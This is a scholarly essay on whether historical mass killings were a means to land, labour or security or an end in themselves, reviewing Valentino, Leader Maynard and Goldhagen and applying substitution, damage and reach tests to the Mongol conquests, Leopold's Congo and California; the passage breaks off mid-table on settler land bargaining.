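# Means or End: Motives for Mass Killing in Human History and What They Predict About Powerful Agents

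## What it means to kill as a means or as an end

Mass killing is a large, coordinated campaign of lethal violence that systematically targets civilians. Such campaigns have killed between 80 million and 200 million people since 1900, according to *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022). They include genocides, massacres by militias, state terror and the bombing of cities. Historians, economists, psychologists and courts have long argued over what the killers wanted. Some seem to have killed to gain something else, such as land, food, labour or safety, while others seem to have wanted their victims dead as an end in itself.

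The difference matters for predicting what a powerful agent will do to a weak one. Killers who want land may stop if they can get it more easily by treaty, or if the killing does them more harm than the land is worth. Killers who want the victims dead have much less reason to stop, because no other arrangement gives them what they want. If most mass killing has been a means to something, a forecast should look at what the powerful need and what the weak can offer them. If much of it has been an end in itself, the forecast depends far more on what the powerful value.

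### Killing, intent and motive

Scholars disagree about how large a campaign must be to count as mass killing. Leader Maynard lists several thresholds: Benjamin Valentino's 50,000 civilian deaths within five years, Alex Bellamy's 5,000 in one campaign, and the 1,000 a year that Valentino used in later statistical work with Jay Ulfelder. Leader Maynard uses 10,000 a year and concedes that any line is rather arbitrary. The choice can affect conclusions about motive, because smaller campaigns need fewer perpetrators and carry lower political risks, so explanations that leave out ideology tend to seem more plausible for them.

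Genocide is a legal category that only partly overlaps with mass killing. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) defines it as any of several listed acts "committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part," a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, "as such". These acts include causing serious bodily or mental harm, so genocide can occur without killing. The definition excludes the murder of a political party or a social class, however many people die.

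Intent is what someone sets out to bring about, and motive is why they want it. A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* has two bombers who are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Only the terror bomber intends the deaths, even though he wants them only as a means and might be glad to win without them. So proving intent, which courts usually have to infer from conduct, does not establish motive. Settlers who exterminate a people to get its land intend the extermination as fully as settlers who do it out of hatred.

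A motive for killing is instrumental when the killers want the deaths for the sake of a further goal and would give up the killing if they could reach that goal more easily another way. The sociologist Vahakn Dadrian described such a motive in 1975 when he called one of his five types of genocide "utilitarian", meaning genocide to obtain wealth. In *Utilitarian Genocide*, Markusen and Bjørnlund cite a much earlier account by the friar Bartolomé de Las Casas, who wrote that the Spaniards in the Americas first made war on the inhabitants and then killed those who tried to recover their liberty. He attributed this to "the desire of Gold".

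A death is incidental when it is a side effect that the agent does not care enough to prevent, rather than the aim or the means. Dadrian classed the forced removal of the Cherokees from Georgia as utilitarian, but many of the Cherokees who died did so of disease and exposure on the way west. The settlers got the land because the Cherokees left, and the deaths did not help them get it.

A motive is terminal when the killers want the victims' death, suffering or absence for its own sake. The Holocaust is the usual example. Daniel Goldhagen, in an extract from PBS's *Worse Than War*, argues that a struggle for power cannot explain the killing, because the Jews of Germany were not rivals to the regime and "had nothing that the Germans wanted". But Leader Maynard calls the idea of killing for killing's sake a caricature, because Nazis who believed in a Jewish world conspiracy thought they were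 protecting the state and the community from an enemy. A central dispute in the field is how far ideology gives killers their goals and how far it only gives them false beliefs about danger.

Moses also raises a moral objection to these labels in *Genocide as a Category Mistake*. He argues that separating killing driven by hatred from "collateral" killing makes people less shocked by bombing, blockades and sanctions, and inadvertently licenses them. That is a good reason not to read "incidental" as "excusable", but prediction still needs the distinction because an indifferent agent and a hostile one will respond to different things.

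It is harder to decide whether deaths were a means or only a foreseen side effect. A commander who seizes a town's last grain can claim that he wanted the grain and merely foresaw the famine. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for when a harm is so closely tied to the means that the agent must have intended it. Disapproval can also bias these judgments. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to describe a result as intentional when they disapprove of it, so people classifying atrocities may be too quick to call the deaths intended.

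### What "terminal" can mean

Some killers enjoy killing or value the act itself. The psychologist Roy Baumeister lists sadistic pleasure as one of four root causes of evil, alongside material gain, threatened egotism and idealism, according to a summary by NCJRS, a US criminal-justice reference service. There are certainly sadists among perpetrators, but sadism doesn't explain whole campaigns well, because these need the support or acquiescence of large parts of a society for months or years. Leader Maynard notes that organisations that recruit killers sometimes go to great lengths to keep sadists and psychopaths out.

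Other people want a group not to exist but take no pleasure in removing it. Dadrian's "optimal" genocide, which aims at total obliteration, fits this description. But someone who wants a group out of the country may settle for expulsion, and someone who objects to its religion or language may settle for forced assimilation, which Dadrian classed separately as cultural genocide. Only people who want every member dead, wherever they live, have no alternative to killing.

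Some people pursue an ideal society that, by definition, has no place for the group. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman compared them to gardeners in a passage of *Modernity and the Holocaust*, reproduced online as *The Garden Culture* (2008). Some gardeners hate weeds and others feel nothing about them, but both pull them up for the sake of the garden's design. Bauman adds that from the point of view of the design "all actions are instrumental", so on his description the killing is a means.

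Killing a group to be rid of it can also be described as part of an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire distinguishes wanting something as a means from wanting it as a realisation of what one already wants for itself. A man who values civility and stops himself from yelling at a drunk under his window is being civil, not using restraint to obtain civility later. In the same way, the absence of weeds is part of having a weed-free garden, not a separate step towards it. When planners want a society without a certain group, both descriptions are right, because the killing is a means to the group's absence and that absence is part of their goal. No amount of land or money will reconcile such planners to the group, though a cheap way of deporting it might lead them to do that instead of killing.

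Bauman's image shows how such a motive would be structured, but it is weaker evidence that particular people had it. In *Agency and structure in Zygmunt Bauman's Modernity and the Holocaust*, Best objects that Bauman leaves so little room for individual choice that he cannot explain why the Holocaust happened when and where it did.

A person can also want the same thing both as a means and as an end. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. A militiaman may want to kill his neighbour both out of hatred and to take his cattle. The psychologists Bushman and Anderson argued in 2001 that their field should give up its own version of the distinction, between hostile and instrumental aggression, partly because it cannot handle acts with several motives. This seems a correct objection to sorting whole acts into two categories, but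 we can still ask how much of the killing would have remained if it had brought no further gain.

### Chains of motive and coalitions of killers

A government may want a valley so that it can give land to settlers, want settlers there to strengthen the nation on a weak frontier, and want a strong nation for its own sake. If it kills the valley's inhabitants to get the land, the killing is instrumental, even though the strong nation it serves is a terminal goal. "Instrumental" and "terminal" therefore describe how someone wants a particular thing, not what type of person they are. A fanatic can kill for entirely practical reasons, and agents with very different ultimate goals often have reason to seek the same resources and safety, a thesis known as instrumental convergence.

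Some links are also easier to replace than others. Settlers who want farms may accept farms somewhere else, but a nationalist who wants a particular valley because his ancestors are buried there will not accept a different one.

A second complication is that people take part in the same mass killing for different reasons. Leader Maynard uses Kjell Anderson's term "perpetrator coalitions" for this mixture, and quotes the historian Thomas Kühne, whose list for the Holocaust and Stalin's Great Terror includes sadists, fanatics, occasional doubters and "unwilling yet submissive collaborators". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Autocrats Kill* reads the Rwandan genocide of 1994 as instrumental to a struggle within the Hutu elite. Within two weeks the hardliners had captured the state and purged reformists such as General Marcel Gatsinzi. A leader could want the massacres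 for that reason while a man at a roadblock killed out of fear, for loot, or because his neighbours were watching. An agency between them might keep killing mainly because that had become its job.

The motives of whoever can start or stop the campaign matter most for prediction. Leader Maynard thinks the people with that power are usually the political elite, since the public seems to have pushed reluctant leaders into mass killing in only a few cases.

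### Three tests

Killers have reason to claim that killing was necessary, so their own explanations are weak evidence of their motives. How they acted when circumstances changed is better evidence. The substitution test is whether the killing would have stopped if the supposed further goal had been met another way. The damage test is whether the killers continued when the killing was hurting their other goals. The reach test is whether they also killed people who had nothing to take and posed no threat.

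An invented case shows how the tests work. A ruler wants a valley worth 100 units, where a small people lives. The ruler would lose 40 units in soldiers, trade and reprisals by killing them, and 55 by driving them out. Leaving them alone would bring no gain or loss. A ruler who wants only the land will kill them, since the net gain is 60 from killing and 45 from expulsion. If a neighbouring state then offers to take the people in, reducing the loss from expulsion to 30, the same ruler will expel them, since expulsion now yields a net gain of 70.

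Suppose instead that the ruler also values the deaths themselves, at 50. Killing is then worth 110, and expulsion with the neighbour's help is worth only 70, so the offer doesn't change the ruler's choice. A ruler who instead values the people's absence at 50, whether they are killed or expelled, gets 110 from killing and 120 from expulsion, and accepts the offer. Another ruler may want only land and safety but wrongly believe that any survivors will come back and do 80 units of damage. For this ruler, expulsion seems to be worth minus 10 even with the neighbour's help, while killing is still worth 60.

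| What the ruler wants | At the start | Neighbour offers refuge | Land is worthless, no offer | Cost above which the ruler stops killing (valuable land, no offer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land only | Kills | Expels | Leaves them alone | 55 |
| Land, and their deaths | Kills | Kills | Kills | 105 |
| Land, and their absence | Kills | Expels | Kills | 55 |
| Land, and safety from an imagined attack | Kills | Kills | Kills | 135 |

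Every ruler in the table stops killing if the losses from it are large enough. Even the one who values the deaths stops once those losses exceed 105, so a campaign that stopped under pressure did not necessarily have an instrumental motive.

The frightened ruler is the bigger difficulty. This ruler places no value on anyone's death, but refuses the substitute, kills for worthless land, and (with these numbers) is harder to deter than the ruler who does value the deaths. All three tests therefore give the wrong result. Correcting the frightened ruler's belief would separate the two rulers. If the frightened ruler were convinced that no attack was coming, the bottom row of the table would become the same as the top one. Such clean corrections are rare in history, and people who already hate a group easily believe that it is dangerous.

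In real cases too, the substitution test only works if the killers believed the substitute would work. Ottoman leaders in 1915 feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. Leader Maynard points out that they had less extreme ways to secure themselves, and that other European empires with similar worries about minorities did not try to annihilate them. On the substitution test, this counts against a purely instrumental motive. But leaders who believed that the whole Armenian population was a danger would have thought the milder options inadequate.

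The damage test is unreliable when leaders miscalculate. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it badly weakened when Germany invaded four years later. In Guatemala, the army's massacres of Maya communities drove many Maya to join the guerrillas it was fighting. Neither result shows that the leaders wanted the deaths for their own sake, because they may well have expected the killing to make them safer. The test works only where there is evidence that they saw the damage and continued anyway.

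Taken alone, the reach test would class almost all mass killings as terminal, because they nearly always include people who present no obvious threat. But killers can have practical reasons for killing such people. Sorting the dangerous from the harmless takes time and money, killers may fear that children will grow up to take revenge, and a massacre of bystanders can frighten everyone else into obedience. It is also seldom literally true that victims have "nothing to take". Goldhagen's claim about Germany's Jews is hard to reconcile with the homes and businesses that the Nazi state took from them. But a state can rob people without killing them, so the useful evidence is what more the killers gained by killing once they already had the property and the victims could not resist.

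## How scholars explain mass killing: strategy, ideology and perceived threat

Scholars who compare genocides first tried to classify them by what the killers wanted. Dadrian's early list of five types included utilitarian genocide, which several later authors kept. Helen Fein wrote in 1984 of "developmental" genocide, in which colonisers remove peoples who stand in the way of economic exploitation. Roger Smith explained the utilitarian type in 1987 as the proposition that "some persons must die so that others may live". In 1990, Frank Chalk and Kurt Jonassohn classified genocides by primary motive, and one of their four types was genocide to acquire wealth. *Utilitarian Genocide* reports broad agreement that European settlers and their descendants have committed most killings of this kind, against indigenous peoples in the Americas, Africa and Australia.

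| Type of genocide | Author | What the killers want | Means or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Dadrian, Smith | Wealth | Instrumental |
| Developmental | Fein | Access to land and resources that a people occupies | Instrumental |
| To acquire economic wealth | Chalk and Jonassohn | Wealth | Instrumental |
| Latent | Dadrian | Something else, usually victory in a war | Neither, since the deaths are incidental |
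| Retributive | Dadrian | Punishment of a particular community | Resists the split |
| Cultural | Dadrian | Assimilation of the group | Resists the split |
| Optimal | Dadrian | Total obliteration of the group | Terminal, unless the killers act from fear |

Retributive killing can be a means or an end, because people punish for different reasons. An army may destroy a rebel town to frighten other towns, or because its officers think the inhabitants deserve to die. In cultural genocide, the group's disappearance may be an end in itself, but killing is only one way to bring it about. Even "optimal" genocide is hard to classify from the label alone, because the killers may have feared any survivors. In *R. J. Rummel on Genocide*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel lists the wish to deal with a perceived threat as a separate motive, alongside hatred or envy, the transformation or purification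 of society, and material gain.

The main objection to such lists is that real cases mix the types. Settlers who wanted land often held racist beliefs about the people living on it. Goldhagen (2009), in *Transformative Politics, Transformative Results*, describes the German assault on Poland as an imperial land grab combined with the deliberate murder of the Polish elite, whom the occupiers expected to lead any resistance. In *Fallacies of the comparative genocide paradigm*, the sociologist Martin Shaw objects more broadly that the field took from the Holocaust a picture of a single, coherent group of perpetrators, driven by hatred, attacking a single group of victims. In practice, several armed groups often take part, and they often attack several populations at once.

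The classifications also contradict each other. According to Karas's *On Mass Killings Generally and Consolidative Mass Killings Specifically* (2022), some scholars put the Holocaust and Rwanda in the same class, while others separate them. Some pair Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge with Mao's Cultural Revolution, while others pair it with Rwanda. The types are more useful for classifying motives than whole campaigns, because one campaign can have several motives. They also don't explain why leaders with a given motive would choose something as extreme as mass killing.

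### Mass killing as a policy

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino offers the best-known explanation. In *Final Solutions*, first published in 2004, Valentino (2013) argues that mass killing usually begins with a small group of powerful leaders and often goes ahead without the active support of the wider society. The leaders choose it to reach their most important goals, counter threats to their power and solve their hardest problems. He thinks ethnic hatred, undemocratic government and social breakdown matter much less than people commonly assume. He had developed this "strategic" approach in his doctoral dissertation, *Final solutions* (2001), from eight cases: the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Armenia, Nazi Germany, Rwanda, Guatemala and Afghanistan. His threshold of 50,000 deaths limits the theory to very large campaigns, but he includes those against political opponents and social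 classes as well as ethnic groups.

Valentino divides mass killings into two categories. Dispossessive killings accompany policies that take things such as property, land or a place in the country from a population, and he lists communist, ethnic and territorial versions. Coercive killings are meant to make other people submit, and their versions are counterguerrilla, terrorist and imperialist. For example, an army that cannot tell guerrillas from villagers may kill or uproot the whole population that feeds the guerrillas.

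Killing meant to coerce an enemy should stop when the enemy gives in. Karas has a similar category, which includes Saddam Hussein's chemical attacks on the Kurds. He notes that Saddam's forces did not go on to hunt down Kurds living in Baghdad. But they kept attacking after the Kurds in certain strongholds had submitted, he adds, which fits the category less well.

Ideology matters more in Valentino's approach than the word "strategic" suggests, because it can supply leaders' goals or their beliefs about danger. He expects communist mass killing to be more likely when leaders give higher priority to radically transforming society, and ethnic mass killing to be more likely when racist or nationalist leaders believe their adversaries pose a greater threat.

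He also argues that the Armenian genocide, the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide were last resorts after emigration and deportation had failed. If so, the killers would have accepted an alternative to killing, at least for a while. Stanton disputes this in *Final Solutions*, a review of the book for the *Wilson Quarterly*. He says that the Ottoman government deported Armenians into the Syrian desert to kill them, and that Hutu extremists let no Tutsi escape from Rwanda. He also thinks the choice of cases favours Valentino, because five of the eight were killings for political reasons rather than genocides in the legal sense.

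Stanton's deeper criticism draws on the sociologist Max Weber's observation that people can use rational means to pursue the most irrational ends. The Nazis planned the death camps meticulously, but their goal was a Europe without Jews, and Valentino does not adequately explain why anyone wanted that. This criticism is a good reply to anyone who infers from careful planning that a killing had an ordinary political purpose. Planning shows that the killers wanted to succeed, and they would also want that if the killing were an end in itself.

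But Stanton adds that the Jews threatened German survival only in Hitler's fantasies, which suggests a different explanation. Someone who sincerely believes such a fantasy resembles the frightened ruler in the invented case of the valley, whose goals were ordinary. Stanton calls the killing irrational, which obscures whether the goal or the belief was strange.

Another political scientist, Michael Desch, suggests in a passage Karas quotes that Valentino may have only a typology, not a theory, showing that mass killing "seems to be purposive rather than an end in itself". Karas adds a problem from the study of war. Since fighting harms both sides, there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer, and anyone who explains a war as strategic has to say why the two sides did not reach it. They may have misjudged each other's strength or doubted that the other side would keep its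 word. Valentino does not ask this question about mass killing.

Karas considers whether victims could have bargained for their safety, and his answers vary by case. In bombing campaigns, the two sides may not know what a new weapon can do. In wars of expansion, he is unsure that a mutually beneficial bargain exists, and there may be nobody who can negotiate for all the people in the way. In the Holocaust, he struggles to see how anything the victims did affected the course of events. So an instrumental motive does not guarantee that the weak can bargain for their safety. They must offer something the killers value more than the gains from killing, and the killers must trust them to deliver it.

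Some instrumental killings have little to do with the victims. Valentino concedes that his scheme does not cover the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66 or in Uganda. Eelco van der Maat proposed a type he calls consolidatory, in which a regime kills members of an outside group in areas it already controls and where there are no real guerrillas. It also kills defectors and removes local leaders on its own side. The violence makes the regime look widely supported and helps it find out who is loyal. This resembles the reading of the Rwandan genocide as a move in a struggle within the Hutu elite. The victims of such a campaign may have nothing to take and pose no danger, so the reach test would wrongly suggest a terminal motive. They also have nothing to bargain with, because the regime's real problem is rivals on its own side.

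### Hatred and the wish to eliminate a group

Many other scholars explain mass killing by extreme goals and hatreds. After the Second World War, Karl Popper, Isaiah Berlin and Hannah Arendt linked it to totalitarian ideologies. The historian Eric Weitz later wrote of "utopias of race and nation". Goldhagen took the most emphatic position in his 1996 work on the Holocaust. According to Leader Maynard, he claimed that mass support among ordinary Germans for "eliminationist anti-Semitism" was the necessary and sufficient motive for the genocide.

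Goldhagen's later general theory is closer to Valentino's than this suggests. He calls eliminationist assaults "strategic political acts". In another extract from *Worse Than War*, published by PBS, he lists five ways to eliminate a group or the harm people expect from it: transforming its identity, repressing it, expelling it, preventing it from reproducing, and exterminating it. Groups use these methods on populations they are in conflict with or see as a danger. On this account, the perpetrators want to be rid of a group or make it harmless, and killing is one of several ways to do so. But Goldhagen rejects the idea that the goal needs no explanation, or that only a few leaders hold it.

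As part of his evidence, Goldhagen compares what different killers took. He thinks that territory was often integral to the killing, as in German South-West Africa, the Belgian Congo and the Armenian genocide, but not when the Germans killed Jews, Sinti and Roma. The Khmer Rouge drove people from their homes and belongings but, unlike many Serbs in Bosnia, did not want the property for themselves. The comparison helps rule out greed, but it does not establish hatred, because killers who did not want land may still have acted out of fear or to deal with rivals.

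Goldhagen's other evidence is cruelty that served no practical purpose. Perpetrators mocked their victims, tortured them, and forced them to do painful and degrading things for amusement. Some put their victims to work in ways that produced very little. This is hard to explain unless somebody wanted the victims to suffer. But it is mainly evidence about the motives of the people who committed the cruelty, who often had not decided on the campaign. Goldhagen himself says that many victims of large campaigns died without any additional act of cruelty.

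Anderton, an economist, argues that mass killing is too common to depend on extreme people or extreme ideas. Researchers have documented more than 40 genocides and at least 100 other mass killings since the Second World War. This is a strong argument against explaining them by rare personalities, but a weaker one against ideology, since hostile ideologies may be common too. Karas argues that mass killing is too rare for ideology to explain, because many societies have deep ideological divisions but few of them have mass killings.

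In *Constructing Victims*, the political scientist Maureen Hiebert defines genocide as killing that is "an end in itself" and not a means to a political or military end. Her theory of why it happens begins with a political culture that already excludes the victim group. Long-term changes then unsettle society, and a crisis leads radical leaders, and later much of the public, to see the group as an enemy within. They come to believe that its mere existence threatens their community's survival. But if they kill for that reason, the killing is a means to survival as they understand it, so Hiebert's explanation is instrumental even though her definition is not. She is right that such killers differ from people who kill for land, because they see the victims' being alive as the danger, which no concession can remove.

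### Security politics and its hardliners

Leader Maynard starts from this kind of fear. He agrees with Valentino that mass killing is a strategy, but denies that strategic circumstances can explain why leaders choose it. Its consequences are so uncertain and dangerous that the case for avoiding it is nearly always at least as good. Most wars and crises pass without mass killing. He argues that the choice depends on how leaders interpret the crisis, and so on their ideology. He defines ideology broadly, as a distinctive political worldview that helps people interpret events and decide what to value.

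He also thinks that scholars who emphasise ideology are wrong to focus on utopias and hatreds, because the usual justifications for mass killing appeal to security, punishment, duty and military necessity. These are the ordinary concerns of armies and police forces, in a radical form. He therefore calls mass killing "ideologically radicalised security politics" and its promoters security hardliners. The historian Dirk Moses has a related idea, "permanent security", which is the attempt to be safe from future threats as well as present ones.

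Leader Maynard identifies six clusters of hardline ideas. Hardliners portray civilians as threats, accuse them of serious crimes, and deny that they share an identity with the political community. They praise violence against civilians as dutiful, tough and soldierly, promise that it will bring great future benefits, and dismiss the alternatives until killing seems unavoidable. The list grew out of six "justificatory mechanisms" that *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Leader Maynard 2014) first presented as recurring features of atrocities. *Ideologies and Mass Violence* (Leader Maynard 2014), a doctoral thesis, applied them to Nazi atrocities, Stalinist repression and the Allied bombing of cities. The thesis included "dehumanisation", which the later book broadened to the denial of a shared identity.

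Four of these ideas could lead the invented ruler who wanted a valley to kill even if he places no value on killing itself. Talk of threats makes him expect harm from survivors. Promises of future benefits raise the value of winning. Dismissing the alternatives rules out expulsion and peace, and denying a shared identity makes the deaths matter less to him. Accusations of guilt and praise for toughness can also make the killing seem good in itself. A ruler who thinks the victims deserve to die, or that killing them is noble, has a reason to kill them even if it brings no advantage.

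These ideas need not convince everyone who takes part. Leader Maynard criticises what he calls the "true believer model", in which ideology matters only if the killers are devoted to it. Once hardline ideas become the norm in an army or party, doubters may go along with them under social pressure, and careerists may use them. So even if many of the killers were half-hearted, he thinks ideology may still have mattered.

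He rejects the usual contrast between ideological and strategic motives, because few real ideologies pursue their ideals without regard for practical concerns, and nobody pursues security without assumptions about who is dangerous and what responses are acceptable. He chose case studies that would be hard for this argument to explain. He finds that the Stalinist terror, which many scholars regard as an attempt to remake society, was mainly an effort to protect the Soviet state from perceived threats. He argues that the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, which looks purely strategic, involved killing hugely disproportionate to any benefit and depended on ideas about air war that long preceded the bombing.

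Karas also thinks the debate between strategy and ideology is misguided, but he separates the two by timescale. In the short term, leaders seem to respond to strategic pressures. He reads reports of Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, a leading figure in the Rwandan genocide, as describing a calculating and somewhat resigned man rather than an excited fanatic. Over longer periods, ideology affects which people organise together and whom they come to see as an enemy. This is compatible with most of Leader Maynard's account, though he would add that Bagosora's calculations also rested on ideological assumptions.

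### Whether the difference lies in goals or beliefs

Leader Maynard disputes the contrast between ideological and strategic motives, which concerns where a motive comes from. The distinction between killing as a means and killing as an end still holds, because a strategic motive can be thoroughly ideological and still be instrumental. He relies on that distinction himself when he calls killing for killing's sake a caricature even of Nazism. If he is right, mass killing is an end in itself less often than it seems, and much of the difference between those who kill and those who don't lies in what they believe.

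In support of this, he argues that people's values change slowly while their picture of the world can change quickly, so a sudden turn to violence is more likely to come from new beliefs. His example is the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, which peaked in 2017. Many supporters of the violence were not very familiar with actual Rohingya. The administrator of a village that excluded Muslims said he had never met one, and thanked Facebook for giving him true information. Another interviewee said she had begun to fear Muslims after seeing the news. Most of these people had little personal stake in the region, so it is hard to dismiss their fears as an excuse for self-interest.

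This is good evidence about supporters but weaker evidence about leaders. The people who spread a story about a threat may not believe it, and they often do have something to gain. The argument about speed is also incomplete, because a crisis may give people who already hated a group their first chance to act. The violence would then be sudden even though their values had not changed.

In a 2023 review in *International Affairs*, Thomas Peak accepted Leader Maynard's conclusion that hardline security politics does not require an especially extreme or hate-centred ideology. One problem with the theory is that if every political worldview counts as an ideology, it is not surprising to find one behind every mass killing. Leader Maynard answers that the particular justifications existed before the violence and help explain whom the killers chose. Another problem is that all four of his main case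 studies are mass killings. He discusses crises that did not lead to one, but gives none of them a full case study, so the book is better at showing how hardline ideas work than at showing how often they lead to killing.

The hardest problem is that what counts as "security" can itself depend on a leader's goals. Leader Maynard acknowledges that what people try to secure depends on what they think their community is and what it is for. A leader who believes that a minority is about to help an invading army is making a prediction, and he could discover that it is false. If he instead thinks of the nation as racially pure and regards the minority's presence as the injury, he may still say that he is defending the nation, but no discovery about the minority's plans would reassure him.

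Supporters of the violence in Myanmar made both kinds of statement. One woman worried that the Islamic State would affect her country, which has many Muslims. Better information might have calmed her. Another complained that Muslims "are swallowing our religion". She may have meant that they planned to impose Islam by force, which is also a claim about the future. If she meant only that too many people of another faith lived in the country, the facts would not have changed her mind.

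## Records of conquest: killing for land, labour and wealth

Conquerors usually want something that other people have, so instrumental motives for killing should be easiest to find in conquest. Conquerors' letters, laws and budgets often record what they hoped to gain, and sometimes what they did when someone offered them an easier way to get it. Four well-known cases differ mainly in how useful the conquered people were to the conquerors alive.

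### Mongol terror and living taxpayers

In the thirteenth century the armies of Chinggis Khan and his successors conquered much of Asia and eastern Europe. They usually invited a city to submit, pay taxes and supply troops, and if it resisted they might kill nearly everyone in it. Refugees carried the news ahead of the army, which gave other cities a strong reason to surrender. Even during massacres the Mongols kept people they could use. Juvayni, a Persian historian who worked for them, wrote that the only people they spared at Nishapur in 1221 were 400 craftsmen.

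Nobody knows how many people died in the Mongol conquests. Juvayni gives 1.3 million for the city of Merv alone, which is probably more than could have lived there. Popular estimates of the total range from about 20 million to 60 million and rest largely on the fall in China's registered population. That number also fell because people fled, starved or avoided the officials who were counting them.

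Two episodes in the official Chinese history of the Mongol dynasty come close to testing whether a ruler will give up a mass killing when offered a better way to get what he wants. Around 1230 a courtier proposed emptying northern China of its people and turning it into pasture. The adviser Yelü Chucai replied that taxes there could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver a year, besides silk and grain, and the khan Ögedei let him try. In 1233 a general wanted to slaughter the people of Kaifeng because the city had resisted. Yelü argued that land was useless without people, and Ögedei limited the punishment to the defeated ruling clan. The source is a flattering biography of Yelü that may exaggerate his influence, but if it is roughly right, the prospect of revenue twice stopped a mass killing.

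The other two tests give less clear results. According to Juvayni, Merv surrendered and the Mongols massacred its people anyway. Killing people who have surrendered undermines a policy of terror, because it gives the next city less reason to surrender. At Nishapur, where the defenders had killed Chinggis's son-in-law, the army reportedly killed even the cats and dogs. That looks like revenge, though a reputation for limitless revenge was also useful to the Mongols.

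Historians also dispute how far the Mongols fought because they believed that heaven had given them the world. In a letter of 1246, the khan Güyük told Pope Innocent IV that God had granted the Mongols every land from sunrise to sunset, and ordered him to come and submit. Some historians think Chinggis already believed this, while others think the doctrine grew out of his victories. If the belief was sincere, the Mongols wanted submission for its own sake as well as for tribute, and would not have accepted friendship or trade instead. Submission would still have satisfied them, though, so on either view most of the killing was a means.

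### Labour in Leopold's Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. When the world price of rubber rose in the 1890s, his officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect it from wild vines. They set quotas, held women hostage until the men delivered, and sent soldiers to attack villages that fell short. Many officers required their soldiers to bring back a severed hand for each cartridge used, as proof that they had not wasted it on hunting.

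Commercial records make the purpose plain. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping line, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and returned carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. Léon Fiévez, a district official, boasted that after he had a hundred people beheaded for failing to supply food, his station had plenty, and that killing them had allowed five hundred others to live.

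There was no census before the 1920s, and estimates of the fall in population run from about one million to more than ten million. These estimates include people who died of hunger, exhaustion and sleeping sickness, and children never born because families had been separated. Disease probably killed more people than soldiers did. Leopold's officials intended the killings that frightened villages into working, but most of the other deaths were incidental.

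The Congo's officials often had little financial reason to keep workers alive, even though the colony depended on their labour. Officials earned bonuses on the rubber they delivered and usually went home after a few years, so someone else would bear the loss when a district ran out of workers. So although the killing damaged the colony's future income, we can infer little about motive from the damage test here.

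The other tests suggest that the killing was instrumental. Soldiers killed women and children who could not have met a quota, but mainly to put pressure on people who could. They did not hunt down Congolese outside the areas they were exploiting. When an international campaign made the system too embarrassing, Leopold handed the colony to the Belgian state in return for payment. Forced labour continued, but with much less killing.

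### Land and the "logic of elimination"

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in 2006 that settlers are more dangerous to local people than colonisers who need them as workers, because settlers bring their own labour and need the local people gone from the land they want. He called this the "logic of elimination". Settler colonialism, he wrote, "destroys to replace" (quoted in Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020, *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*). Settlers have this reason to eliminate the occupants for as long as they want the land, whatever the occupants do.

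Wolfe supported this by contrasting two American racial rules. Anyone with a black ancestor tended to count as black, which increased the number of people slaveholders could own. People with white ancestors tended to count as less Indian, which reduced the number who could claim land. He used "elimination" to mean expulsion, the removal of children and forced assimilation as well as killing. His argument therefore predicts that settlers will want a people to disappear as owners of the land, but not when they will kill to achieve this.

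In California, settlers often killed Indians for their land. The United States seized the territory in 1846, and the gold rush began two years later. Between 1846 and 1873 the Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000, according to UCLA's *An American Genocide*, a summary of a book by the historian Benjamin Madley. Most of these people died of disease, hunger and forced labour. Estimates of the number killed vary widely. Wikipedia's *California genocide* lists one of under 2,000, two of around 4,500, and Madley's of 9,492 to 16,094. It also reports that settlers took between 10,000 and 27,000 people as forced labourers, so they wanted labour as well as land.

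In January 1851, California Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect a war of extermination until the Indians were extinct. The state paid volunteer militias to hunt Indians, and Congress later reimbursed much of the cost. Madley says in Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide* that legislators allowed the state to raise another $600,000 in 1863 to encourage men to enlist. He attributes between 1,688 and 3,741 of the killings to the US Army.

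In 1851 and 1852 federal commissioners negotiated an alternative, eighteen treaties that would have moved many tribes onto reserves covering about 7 per cent of the state. California's politicians objected that the reserves included valuable land, and the US Senate rejected the treaties. On the substitution test, this is what one would expect of people who wanted the land and would reject even an easier way of ending the conflict if it meant giving some of it up. The damage test is hard to apply because the killing did little damage to the settlers' interests. Ranchers lost some workers, but immigrants soon replaced them.

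The reach test suggests a motive beyond land. Newsweek retells an account of four ranchers who tracked a band of Yana Indians to a cave and killed thirty, including children. One of the men used a revolver on the children because he could not bear what his heavy rifle did to their bodies. He does not seem to have enjoyed killing them, but he thought they had to die. He may have hated Indians or feared what the survivors would do, but we cannot tell which from the account. Militiamen were also paid to go on expeditions, which gave them a motive unconnected with land or hatred.

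### When the stronger side bargains and when it seizes

Settlers in North America wanted land for centuries, but they bought much of it. *Raid or Trade* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) proposes an economic model to explain why, in which each side compares what it can get by negotiating with what it expects from a war. Karas noted of wars in general that there should usually be a deal both sides prefer to fighting. In this case, the deal is a price for the land.

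Suppose a valley is worth 100 to a group of settlers and 100 to the tribe that lives there. Both sides think the settlers would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 20. War is then worth 50 to the settlers (70 minus 20) and 10 to the tribe (30 minus 20). The settlers will pay up to 50 for the valley, and the tribe will accept anything above 10, so they can agree on a sale. The other rows of the table change one or two of these assumptions.

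| Situation | Least the tribe will accept | Most the settlers will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides think the settlers have a 70% chance, and each pays for its own war | 10 | 50 | Sale |
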